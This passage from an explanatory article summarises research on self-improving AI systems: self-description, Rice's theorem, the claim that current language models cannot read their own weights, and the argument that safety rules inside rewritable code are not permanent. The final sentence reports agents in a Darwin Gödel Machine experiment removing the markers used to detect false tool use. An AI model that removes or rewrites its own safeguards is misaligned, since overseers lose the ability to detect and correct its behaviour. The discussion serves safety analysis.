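- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code.
- **Directedness.** The system itself computes each change, instead of changing through random mutations or another agent's edits.

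Even when a change alters nothing, the system has to write out its entire code to produce the new version, so it needs a complete description of itself. A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part. The system therefore needs a stored description and a mechanism that expands it into the whole code, much like a program that prints its own source.

The argument works only if the system is self-contained. An ordinary program can read its own code from a file, and the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit code that the surrounding system gives them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that such systems depend on outside support and so are not fully autonomous, but this does not show that their improvement has to stop. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no program, even one with a complete copy of the code, can determine in every case whether a change is an improvement.

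They find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. The models can report some of their abilities and sometimes predict their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they can read or control all their weights. The weights are far too large to fit within the amount of text a model can process at once.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also argue that no safety rule is permanent if it is part of the code that a system can rewrite. In their proof, they choose how the program modifies itself and use an evaluator that accepts every change. A particular program with a fixed way of modifying itself might never alter the rule. Still, if such a system can rewrite its safeguards, they stay in place only if it chooses to keep them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore recommend enforcing the rules from outside, where the system has no write access. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment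 with false tool use, the agents had access to the markers, and some agents removed them.
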